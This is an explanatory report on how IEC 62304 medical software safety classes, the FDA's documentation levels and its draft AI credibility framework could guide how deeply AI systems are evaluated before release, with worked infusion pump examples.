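# Using medical software safety classes to set how deeply AI systems are evaluated

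## The basic ideas behind safety classes and AI evaluation

Organisations that build AI systems usually test them before release for ways they could cause harm. Testing takes weeks and requires money and expert time, so a team with a fixed budget has to divide it among the systems it plans to release. Suppose the team has a tool that sorts customer emails, an assistant that drafts discharge letters for a hospital, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that other companies will build into their own products. Splitting the budget equally would probably waste effort on the email tool. The team could instead divide it according to how bad a failure could be, how likely one is, what the model can do, or the results of early tests.

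For decades, medical device makers have faced a version of this problem in deciding how much to test their software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates their products in the United States, and its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) says that "a developer cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It advises makers to scale their effort with the software's complexity and safety risk, regardless of the firm's size or resources. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, turns a similar idea into a procedure. The maker assigns software a safety class of A, B or C according to the harm its failure could cause, and higher classes require more work.

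Can the same practice set how much evaluation an AI system gets before release? And does it still work when nobody can predict how bad the worst harm might be?

### Harm, severity and risk

IEC 62304 bases its treatment of risk on ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices. In that standard, ISO (2019) defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. *Severity* is the "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard", as the standard is quoted by the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy. *Risk* combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs.

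An infusion pump shows how these terms relate. The pump feeds fluid or medicine into a patient at a rate a nurse enters. On some pumps, one key press can register more than once, a fault called key bounce. In one case from the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, the user programs 10 mL per hour and the pump registers 100. The hazard is the excess medicine, and the hazardous situation begins when the pump starts delivering it to a patient at the wrong rate. The harm is any injury the overdose causes. Its severity depends on what is in the bag, since ten times too much of a strong sedative is more dangerous than ten times too much salt water.

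The probability is the chance that the key bounces, the nurse misses the wrong number on the display, and the extra dose hurts this particular patient. A manufacturer's notice for one family of pumps, reproduced in *Human Error?*, likewise warns of serious patient harm if the user does not catch the error while checking the programmed rate. That check is an external risk control, a safeguard outside the software that prevents or limits harm when the software fails.

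Severity and probability need to be kept separate because some rules for setting test effort use severity alone and others use both. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind ISO 14971, illustrates the distinction with a chart. Severity runs across it from minor to fatal, probability runs up it from improbable to frequent, and the colour of each cell marks the risk as negligible, worth reducing further or unacceptable. A rule based on severity alone uses only the column, so two devices that could each kill a patient get the same treatment even if one is a thousand times less likely to do so. A rule based on risk uses the cell, so the maker needs a believable estimate of probability. ISO 14971 requires makers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the acceptable level.

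The vocabulary carries over to AI fairly well. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk in nearly the same words as ISO 14971. The medical standards also cover harm that reaches the patient through someone else's decision. IEC (2015) tells makers to count hazardous situations that software causes indirectly, such as by giving misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment. Much of the harm a language model could do would happen this way. The vocabulary fits less well for harms such as the unfair refusal of a loan, which is neither an injury nor property damage in any ordinary sense.

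### Verification, validation and intended use

Medical device regulation separates verification from validation, though everyday speech and many software textbooks treat them as the same thing. *Verification* means checking that software meets its written requirements, and *validation* means checking that the finished product does what its users need in its real setting. One of the FDA's examples of pump problems is a "Start Infusion" key placed next to the "Power" key, so that a nurse trying to start an infusion may turn the pump off instead. If each key works as specified, the pump would pass verification but fail validation.

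IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software. Its classes therefore govern development and verification work, and anyone who borrows them for AI has to allow for that. An AI evaluation often has more in common with validation, because nobody can write a full list of requirements for a model that will answer almost any question. The 2002 FDA guidance holds that software validation cannot be completed without such a written specification. It also warns that testing alone is usually not enough to establish confidence in software, and it recommends combining tests with inspections, analyses and a controlled development process. (Later guidance from the FDA, on software for production and quality systems, supplements this document and replaces only part of it.)

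Validation requires a fixed *intended use*, which is the purpose, users and setting for which the maker says a product is meant. For a medical device, according to ISO, it typically includes the medical condition, the patient population, the part of the body, the kind of user, the environment and the operating principle. A pump meant for trained nurses on a hospital ward has different hazardous situations from the same pump in a patient's kitchen. Makers must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is any use, deliberate or accidental, that they did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. As van Vroonhoven explains, a clear description of the intended use marks the boundary between correct use and misuse. Without that description, a maker would struggle to list the hazardous situations or judge how severe the worst one is.

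### Models, systems and evaluations

With AI, it is often unclear what the product is. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definitions of "AI model" or "AI system". For today's neural networks, the paper proposes that a *model* consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A *system* consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A chatbot, for instance, is a system because it combines a model with other components, which may include standing instructions, content filters, a search tool and a chat window.

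The difference between a model and a system can determine who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court put the fault on the developer of the system rather than on the underlying model, because it found that components of the app had elicited the behaviour. Tests of the model alone might have missed the problem. Testing only the system can also mislead, since filters around a model can hide what the model is able to do. The European Commission notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions and not only by answering questions, typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

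A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that people can put to many uses, most of them not chosen by its developer. The legal definition quoted alongside *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act refers to a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems built by others. Such a model has no intended use in the way an infusion pump does. The same language model might run inside both the email sorter, where a mistake means a misfiled complaint, and the hospital assistant, where a mistake means a wrong dose on a discharge letter. It therefore helps to have a separate term, *deployment harm*, for the harm an AI system could cause in the particular use and setting in which its maker releases it.

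An *AI evaluation* is a structured attempt to find out what a model or system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators may put multiple-choice questions to a model, set it a long task with software tools, try to persuade it to break its safety rules, or watch people use it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose models can use to show how they comply with the EU AI Act, uses "model evaluations" for a range of methods for assessing systemic risks. These are, roughly, risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models, not systems, but they should still consider the system around the model when they assess risk.

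### The parts of evaluation depth

*Evaluation depth* is how much testing an AI system gets and how demanding that testing is. It has several parts, and a team can raise or lower each separately.

The number of test cases in an evaluation is easy to confuse with the range of scenarios, but ten thousand rewordings of one question still cover a narrow range. Realism is a third, separate property. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the tests differ in all three properties. HonestCyberEval shows the model the specific stretches of code where its designers planted the flaws, which keeps the test cheap but removes much of the real difficulty. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security professionals and covers more stages of an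 attack. CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws and requires the model to find flaws and then exploit them. Its extra cases also give stronger statistical support to the result, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A low score may only mean that they did not get it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU Code as requiring elicitation methods that match both the model's expected use and the abilities of the people who might misuse it. Testers can give the model more computing time per answer, better prompts, extra training, software tools, or scaffolding, which is a program that guides the model through a task in steps. They can also allow it several attempts and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeds.

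Experts matter most where a layperson could not judge the answer. For example, it takes a trained biologist to tell whether a laboratory procedure written by a model would work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires outside evaluators to have relevant technical expertise, either academic or professional.

Testers' access to an AI system determines which evaluation methods they can use. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens the internals fully and lets testers retrain the model. Testers can also better choose where to look for problems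 if they know about the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own results. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and that white-box access may suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply. Deeper access increases the developer's risk of leaks and requires it to find staff to manage the arrangement.

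Testers can also get worse access in practice than the agreement suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists cases in which providers silently switched to a weaker version of the model when their servers were overloaded, or updated the model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

Medical and AI practice agree most readily, in principle, on the need for independence. The FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and prefers independent evaluation, especially for higher-risk uses, but it allows a firm to use its own staff if they had no part in the design. According to research surveyed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), evidence about AI models is credible only if outsiders can examine the models independently of the developer, but developers still decide who gets access and in what form. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed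 to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the independence of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer could also undermine an assessment or its credibility by having too much say over evaluators' access, notes or records.

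Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. Two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and rerun them.

An evaluation can be deep in one respect and shallow in others. If a developer's own staff put five thousand multiple-choice questions to a model in an afternoon, the evaluation has many questions but is shallow in nearly every other respect. White-box access helps testers little if they have only three days to use it. An instruction to test one system "more" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts of the evaluation should increase.

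Approaches also differ on whether the amount of evaluation should depend on a company's size. The FDA's guidance rules out firm size as a basis for the amount of validation, whereas Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of an evaluation against the provider's size and capacity.

### Four views on what should set the depth

One approach is to apply the medical practice to AI and set the depth of evaluation by the worst harm a system could cause. Another is to start every system on simple tests and move to more demanding ones when the results are worrying or unclear. Some developers' policies classify general-purpose models by capability, so a model that reaches a stated level of ability gets more evaluation or stronger safeguards whatever its eventual use. The last approach is to use no graded classes and either hold every system to one demanding standard or require its developer to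 make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

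## How IEC 62304 assigns a safety class and what each class requires

The safety classes in IEC 62304 date from 2006. The standard developed from a 2001 American standard that had no classes. *Medical device software* (2016), the US edition of IEC 62304 published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), lists the classes among the major differences between the two standards. The international committee rewrote the rule for assigning classes in 2015.

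Under the current rule, in clause 4.3, the maker asks whether the software can contribute to a hazardous situation, whether the risk is still unacceptable after counting the safeguards outside the software, and, if so, how severe the resulting harm could be.

### From three questions to a class

Software that cannot contribute to any hazardous situation goes into class A. A program that counts the pumps a hospital owns might qualify, but one that shows a patient's readings to a doctor probably would not, because makers must account for harm caused by misleading information.

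If the software can contribute to a hazardous situation, the maker estimates the resulting risk, counting only risk controls outside the software, and compares it with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is acceptable, the software is still class A. A failure of class A software could therefore hurt someone, provided that the chance is small enough for the maker to accept. People often summarise class A as "no injury possible", which is narrower than the definition in IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment that rewrote the rule.

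Severity is used only to separate class B from class C. When the risk is unacceptable, the software is class B if the worst possible injury is not serious, and class C if someone could die or be seriously injured. A *serious injury* is one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A burn that heals by itself would point to class B, while one that needs surgery to save the use of a hand would point to class C.

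The rule counts harm to "the patient, operator, or other people". Damage to property or the environment does not affect the class, although ISO 14971 treats both as harm.

Under the 2006 edition, the maker first assigned a class based on the injury a software failure could cause, with A for no injury, B for a non-serious injury and C for death or serious injury. A hardware safeguard could then lower the class if it reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under the 2015 rule, the maker considers whether the risk is acceptable before considering severity, and can count safeguards other than hardware. For example, a failure might be able to kill a patient, but only if several unlikely events followed it. That software would start in class C under the 2006 rule, but could be class A from the start under the 2015 rule if the maker judged the risk acceptable. Slides by a member of the team drafting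 the next edition, published by the quality management software company Qualio, describe the 2015 change as "softening" the classification.

"Use the worst possible harm" describes the 2006 rule better than the current one, which matters to anyone who wants to borrow the classes for AI. The 2015 rule combines severity with a judgement about risk, but it restricts which probabilities can count in that judgement.

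The 2015 wording puts software in class B or C only if its risk is unacceptable. As the Johner Institute points out, makers generally cannot sell products with unacceptable risks, so on a literal reading only class A software could reach the market. The definition makes sense if the maker rates the risk provisionally, as though the software had already failed and nothing inside it would catch the failure. If the risk is unacceptable on those terms, the software needs the extra work of class B or C, which helps make the finished product's risk acceptable.

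### Why the maker assumes that the software fails

The Johner Institute quotes this rule from IEC 62304: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." A maker therefore cannot lower the class by arguing that its code is reliable. A software fault is a design mistake that causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur. Engineers can measure how fast metal parts wear out, but they have no agreed way to estimate how often a new program will meet those conditions.

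Other probabilities still count. Suppose a maker believes that its pump software causes an overdose once in a million infusions. A hardware cut-off misses one overdose in 1,000, and one in ten of the overdoses it misses causes serious injury. (These figures are illustrative.) With the maker's own estimate of software reliability, the chance of serious injury per infusion would be

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 billion.

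For classification, the first term is set to 1, so the result is 1 in 10,000. This removes the least certain number from the calculation but keeps the estimates of how well the cut-off works and how often an overdose does lasting damage.

The maker then has to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. The amendment refers that question to ISO 14971, which lets the maker's management set the acceptable level of risk. Two companies with identical pumps could therefore assign different safety classes without either making a mistake in the analysis.

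The assumption that every software fault is certain to occur applies only to classification. The Johner Institute notes that makers tend to overlook this limit. They might then apply the assumption throughout their risk analysis, which would make it hard to tell rare faults from common ones.

### Which safeguards can lower the class

If software starts in class B or C, its maker may add safeguards outside it, or rearrange the device around it, and then classify the software again. IEC lists hardware, an independent software system and health care procedures as possible external risk controls. In the Johner Institute's examples, the shape of a mechanism can keep a motor from trapping a finger, and a motor can have a top speed that no command can exceed. Its other examples are a second software system, on its own hardware, that checks the results of the first and steps in after a fault, and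 a user who checks a value before the device acts on it.

"External" means outside the software system, so a limiter inside the pump's casing counts. A monitoring routine inside the same software system does not count towards a lower class, even if it makes the device safer. One reason is that a fault serious enough to corrupt a calculation could also disable the routine that checks it.

The maker has to show that each safeguard is in place and works. When the safeguard is a person, this usually means usability testing, in which representative users try the device and the maker sees whether they notice the error. An instruction in the manual to "check the dose" would be weak evidence by itself. A second software system used as a safeguard needs its own class, which can be high because its failure could allow the harm it is meant to prevent.

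An AI system's safety class would depend on where the developer drew the boundary of the software. Suppose a hospital assistant consists of a language model and a filter that blocks dangerous doses. If the developer classified the whole assistant, the filter would be internal and could not lower the class. If the developer classified only the model, the filter might count as external if it was independent enough. A pharmacist who approves every dose would be external in either case, but the developer would still need evidence that pharmacists catch the errors.

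### An infusion pump with and without a flow limiter

Suppose a nurse sets a hospital pump to deliver a strong sedative at 10 mL per hour. The dosing software converts this rate into a motor speed, but a fault in the calculation makes the motor deliver 100 mL per hour while the display still shows 10. Both rates are illustrative.

Without a flow limiter, the software can contribute to a hazardous situation, and the maker has to assume that the fault occurs. By checking the display, the nurse could catch a key that registered twice, but not this fault, because the display shows the rate she intended. If nothing else outside the software would stop the flow, the patient could stop breathing. The risk is unacceptable and the possible harm is death, so the dosing software is class C.

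Now suppose the maker adds a mechanical restrictor that the software cannot override. The class depends on how tightly it limits the flow:

- With a limit of 12 mL per hour, the worst overdose is a fifth more than the nurse intended. If clinical evidence shows that the pump's patients can tolerate this, the risk may be acceptable and the software could be class A.
- With a limit of 30 mL per hour, a patient might be drowsy for hours but recover fully. If the maker still considers that risk unacceptable, the software is class B.
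- With a limit of 500 mL per hour, which the pump might need if the ward also uses it to replace lost fluids quickly, the restrictor does nothing to prevent the tenfold overdose. The software stays in class C.

The limiter protects only against too much medicine. Some intensive care patients depend on a drug that keeps their blood pressure up, and a software fault that stopped the motor could kill one of them. The maker has to classify by the worst case, so if the pump's intended use includes such drugs, its dosing software remains class C unless another external safeguard protects against underdosing. An independent alarm might do so if a nurse could respond in time.

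All these versions of the pump run the same code, with the same faults, and differ only in their hardware and intended use. A safety class therefore applies to software in a particular device, and the maker has to reconsider it when the device or its use changes. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a class for each deployment, which is hard to assign to a general-purpose model before anyone knows where it will run.

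### Parts, groups and unclassified software

Most medical software has several parts, and each part inherits the class of the whole system unless the maker documents a reason for treating it differently and explains how the design separates it from the rest. For example, if a pump's software system is class C, the part that keeps a usage log is class C by default, as is the part that controls the dose.

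The amendment's example of separation is running parts on different processors that share no resources. Other methods are acceptable if the design makes the separation effective. The Johner Institute recommends looking at how strongly the parts depend on each other. A log that never calls the dosing code is easier to defend as separate than one that does. The pump software as a whole keeps the class of its highest-classed part, even if the log's class is lowered. A maker that handles several parts as a group must likewise do the work required for the highest class among them, unless it records a reason for using a lower one.

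Until the maker assigns a class, the requirements for class C apply, so a maker that wants to do less work has to justify a lower class. An AI developer that adopted this rule would give unassessed systems the most demanding evaluation by default, and unclear cases would not end up in the lowest class just because nobody had examined them.

The 2015 amendment also added a separate route for *legacy software*, software that is legally on sale but lacks enough evidence that its maker developed it according to the current standard. The maker reviews reports of incidents and near misses, then compares its existing records with those the safety class requires. It can decide which gaps to fill by estimating how much each missing piece of work would reduce the risk, but it needs at least the records of system tests. A developer introducing safety classes for AI would face a similar problem with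 models that customers already use.

### What the maker has to do in each class

IEC defines compliance as carrying out all the processes, activities and tasks that the standard requires for the software's class. The main development tasks are as follows.

| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document the architecture (the main parts and how they connect) | No | Yes | Yes, including any separation needed to control risk |
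| Document the detailed design | No | No, but divide the software into units | Yes, for each unit and its interfaces |
| Verify each unit | No | Yes | Yes, with additional acceptance criteria |
| Test how the units work together (integration testing) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the complete software against its requirements (system testing) | Yes, since 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Release the software | Complete verification, record known defects and archive the software | As for A, and confirm that all planned tasks are complete | As for B |

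A *unit* is the smallest part into which the maker divides the software. The maker decides how small the units are, so the makers of two class C products can examine them at different levels of detail.

The requirements increase most between class A and class B. For class A software, the maker writes requirements, tests the complete software against them and controls its release, but does not have to document the software's internal structure. For class B, the maker must also describe that structure, check the units and test them together. It also needs a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect common in its programming technology and showing that they do not create unacceptable risk. Class C mainly adds the detailed design and stricter criteria for the units, such as whether each one handles faults correctly and sets its variables to sensible starting values.

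The Johner Institute considers many arguments over whether software is class B or C a waste of time, since professional developers would do detailed design and unit testing anyway. It advises manufacturers to build everything to class C.

Before 2015, IEC 62304 did not require system testing for class A software. The 2015 amendment required makers of class A software to test the system, investigate problems found in the tests, and retest after changes. It also made it easier for software to qualify as class A.

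### Kinds of work, not numbers of tests

The safety class determines which tasks the maker carries out, but not how many tests it runs. In every class, the maker must confirm that it has tested or otherwise verified all the software requirements, that each requirement can be traced to its test, and that the results meet the pass criteria. The number of test cases therefore depends largely on the number and complexity of the requirements. A class A scheduling tool with 300 requirements could easily need more test cases than a class C dosing module with 30.

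All three classes also require the same test records, which include the expected and actual results, the software version, the equipment and tools, the date and the name of the person responsible. The maker has to judge whether its test procedures are adequate, but the standard does not set a number of test cases or a pass rate with a margin of error. Makers can also choose their own methods. An auditor checks compliance by inspecting the documents and assessing whether the maker did the required tasks.

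An AI team that copied the IEC 62304 classes would have a list of activities for each class, but it would still have to decide how many prompts to run, how realistic to make them and how long to give the experts, which are all part of evaluation depth. The classes probably correspond most closely to evaluation depth in the access they require. The maker of class A software can check it from the outside, while the maker of class C software has to examine its smallest parts and the connections between them, much as an evaluator with white-box access looks inside a model.

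The comparison only partly fits neural networks. Training sets a network's parameters, so nobody writes a detailed design that explains what each part should do. A developer can document and test the ordinary code around the model as class C requires. For the model itself, the developer would need substitutes for much of the work that distinguishes class C from class A.

Like validation, final release of the device falls outside the standard. The table includes a release step, but the 2015 amendment renamed it "Software release for utilization at a system level". In this step, the software team hands its work to the people building the complete device, before the device goes to hospitals. Other standards, including IEC 60601-1 for medical electrical equipment and IEC 82304-1 for health software products, cover validation and the other product-level work. The medical classes therefore offer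 a precedent for scaling the work of building and verifying software, but they do not show how to scale validation.

### The FDA's documentation levels

The FDA also divides device software by possible harm, though for a narrower purpose. Its 2023 guidance on premarket submissions for device software replaced three "levels of concern" with two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies when a failure or flaw in the software could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Basic applies to other device software.

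The FDA asks makers to assess this risk before they apply any risk controls, whereas under IEC 62304 they take external controls into account before assigning a class. The sedative pump with the tight flow limiter could therefore be class A under IEC 62304 and still need the FDA's Enhanced documentation, because an overdose could kill without the limiter. The FDA's approach avoids disputes over how well the limiter works, but makers who fit one get no reduction in paperwork. Under IEC 62304, a good external safeguard can cut development costs considerably, so makers have an incentive both to add safeguards and to overstate how well they work.

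The FDA's level also differs from the IEC class in what it governs, because it determines what a maker submits for review. With Enhanced documentation, for example, the maker submits its detailed design and its unit and integration test protocols and results, which it can otherwise keep in its own files. The Johner Institute stresses that the level does not reduce the documents the maker has to create, and that the FDA's validation guidance does not distinguish between documentation levels. There is therefore no simple conversion between the FDA's levels and the IEC classes.

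An AI policy could use either idea, varying how much evaluation a developer performs or how much of the evidence an outside reviewer sees. A developer could also combine them, for example by running the same core tests on every system but giving reviewers the full records only where a failure could kill someone.

### The draft second edition

The IEC committee is drafting a second edition that would replace the three classes with two "software process rigour levels". According to *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), a summary by the testing and certification organisation NSF, level I essentially replaces class A and level II replaces classes B and C. The draft would also use "harm" in the wider sense of ISO 14971.

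Merging classes B and C would remove the need to decide whether an injury counts as serious, but the distinction might remain in practice. The Johner Institute reports that the German standards committee has discussed letting manufacturers reintroduce something like the old classes B and C within level II, in their own development plans.

The design brief for the new edition also suggests varying how rigorously makers carry out a task. For design reviews, it gives a range from pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code, to a formal review. The current classes mostly determine whether a task is required, so this change would bring the standard closer to what an AI team needs, although it still wouldn't specify how many tests to run.

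Sources disagree sharply about when the second edition will appear. Critical Software, an engineering company that sells help with the standard, has published at least two versions of its page *IEC 62304 Edition 2*. One version announced publication on 12 August 2026. Another says that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had to deal with almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 committee draft and was preparing a second committee draft. The institute expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, and it reports that the IEC's own forecast is October 2028.

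The later dates are much more credible. ISS's *Health software*, the Serbian standards body's copy of the IEC project record, lists a committee draft for 29 May 2026, which is inconsistent with a final draft stage starting that same month. The Qualio slides also give 2028, with a question mark. IEC has dropped a second edition before, after a 2021 draft that already included a clause on software process rigour levels. The 2015 rule and its three classes remain in force, and the details of the new levels could still change.

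The draft extends the standard from medical device software to health software in general, including software that contains AI. Early summaries called this a major addition, and NSF described new planning requirements for AI development. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a vendor's review of the draft, reports that by July 2026 the AI guidance had moved into an annex that creates no new mandatory requirements. The draft's scope, published on the British standards body BSI's page *Medical device software*, also excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI health software. Makers would have to use other standards and technical sources for those.

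## The case for letting possible harm set evaluation depth

A developer could adopt the central idea of IEC 62304 without its list of tasks. The developer would first rate how much harm each system could do once deployed, then evaluate the systems that could do the most harm in the most depth.

### Spending more where a failure would be worse

Testing is worth paying for because it finds faults before they hurt someone. Let p be the chance that a system has a harmful fault, d the chance that another week of testing would find it, and H the harm the fault would otherwise do, expressed in money for convenience. The expected benefit of that week is then

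p × d × H.

Suppose, for illustration, that a week of testing costs €10,000, and that p is 10% and d is 20% for both the email sorter and the hospital assistant that drafts discharge letters. If a fault in the email sorter would cost €5,000 to fix, the week's expected benefit is €100, and the team should spend its time elsewhere. If a fault in the discharge letters would do €2 million of harm, the first week's expected benefit is €40,000. Later weeks bring less because testers tend to find the easy faults first, but each week still covers its cost until d falls to 5%.

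All three terms matter, but the main reason to rate systems by H alone instead of the whole product is that a team knows little about p before it tests a system, and much of the point of testing is to learn p. The team usually knows more about H, which depends on what the system is for and who relies on it. IEC 62304 deals with the same problem by having makers assume that the software fails. A rule based on severity will still waste effort where the team has good reason to think p is low, as with a small update to a system that has run safely for years.

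Developers can also easily define probability in whichever way suits them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system may be tiny while the chance of at least one harmful interaction during the year is high. If one conversation in a million does harm, a service with ten million conversations a year should expect about ten harmful ones, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A developer could quote either figure. A provider that estimates probability only from the incidents it has seen can also lower its estimate by collecting less data. A rule that starts from severity removes most of the incentive to do so.

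Severity is also hard to measure, especially outside medicine. According to Gasiola and colleagues, a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, property may be worth more to its owner than its price, and one system's effects may spread across millions of people. They conclude that assessors can still rank harms that they cannot price. Safety classes need only a ranking, so this problem affects them less than it affects the formula above, although someone still has to decide whether a serious breach of privacy ranks above a minor injury.

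### Settling the amount of testing before the results are in

A developer with a release date has reasons to stop testing early. Suppose a team runs 200 test conversations, finds nothing alarming and decides that 200 was enough. If it had found three dangerous answers, it might have fixed them, run another 200 and stopped after the first clean round. In both cases the results influence how much the team tests, so the clean round is weaker evidence than it looks.

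Assigning a class beforehand makes it harder to cut testing short. If the team has written down that a system of this class gets 2,000 test conversations, two clinicians and an outside reviewer, it cannot stop at 200 conversations without breaking its own rule, and other people can check whether it did. A written class also gives testers something to cite when a manager wants to release early.

How well this works depends on how precisely each class defines the required work. An IEC 62304 class does not set a number of tests, so a developer can comply with it and still stop each task when convenient. Specifying the amount of testing would also do little good if the developer chose too low a class at the start.

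### The FDA's draft on AI in drug submissions

The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), contains the most fully developed scheme of this kind. It applies to AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. A company might use such a model to predict how the body processes a drug, or to sort reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale. The draft does not cover drug discovery, and it covers office uses, such as writing a submission, only if they affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

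The aim is to establish a model's *credibility*, which means justified trust in its performance for one particular use. The company works through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role and any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible in that context.
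5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In the third step, the company separately rates *model influence*, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. Model risk rises with either.

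The FDA illustrates the ratings with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model risk is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home (high influence), and a wrongly classified participant could have the reaction where proper treatment isn't available (high consequence). Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks images of them for the right fill level. The consequence is again high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

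The sample measurement serves the same purpose as an external risk control in IEC 62304, but it lowers the risk by only one level, whereas the tight flow limiter could move the pump's software from class C to class A. Decision consequence also differs from severity alone, because the FDA recommends considering how probable the bad outcome is as well as how severe. Companies should judge decision consequence without regard to how they use the model, so that they cannot count the same safeguard twice.

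The rating affects how much evidence the company needs. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for only minimal information about the design, data, training and tests. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more, and the model should have to meet a stricter standard. The list includes test data that the developers did not use to build the model, perhaps from a different clinical trial or health system, and a margin of uncertainty around every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The draft leaves sample sizes and pass marks for the company and the agency to discuss.

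The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and test plan with it before testing. A company can still change its tests after seeing some results, but it has to report the change. If the evidence turns out to be too weak for the level of risk, the company can test more rigorously, add development data or change its modelling approach. It can also add safeguards, or use other evidence so that less depends on the model. If none of this is enough, it has to revise or abandon the planned use of the model.

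The first three steps draw on ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging whether a computer model used in work on a medical device is credible. The FDA took from it the high-level ideas of the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk. ASME wrote the standard for physics-based models, such as a calculation of the stresses in an implant. An engineer can inspect the equations in such a model much more easily than the parameters of a neural network. Even so, by borrowing from the standard, the FDA showed that it considers a medical method of rating risk applicable to AI, but the advice on what evidence to collect for each rating had to cover matters specific to AI, such as training data.

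The scheme was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, in Drug Discovery News, also listed it as "still pending finalization". In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten guiding principles for AI in drug development (FDA, 2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer had made it unclear who leads the agency's work on AI, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The agency has also asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

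The draft is a good precedent for designing a scheme, but it contains no data on whether companies that rate their models this way catch more faults.

### Severity first in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the same principle to legal duties. Gasiola and colleagues count three levels of risk in the Act, which bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, and leaves minimal-risk systems to voluntary codes. (The European Commission also refers to "limited" risk, which some legal scholars do not accept as a separate level.) A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, or because its use is listed among the sensitive areas in Annex III. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include running a risk management system and reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

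The Act's definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and severity. An obvious method is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results, which gives the *expected risk*. A catastrophe with a severity score of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a million then counts for 1 point, as does a nuisance with a score of 10 and a probability of one in ten. A regulator who set a threshold at 2 points would act on neither.

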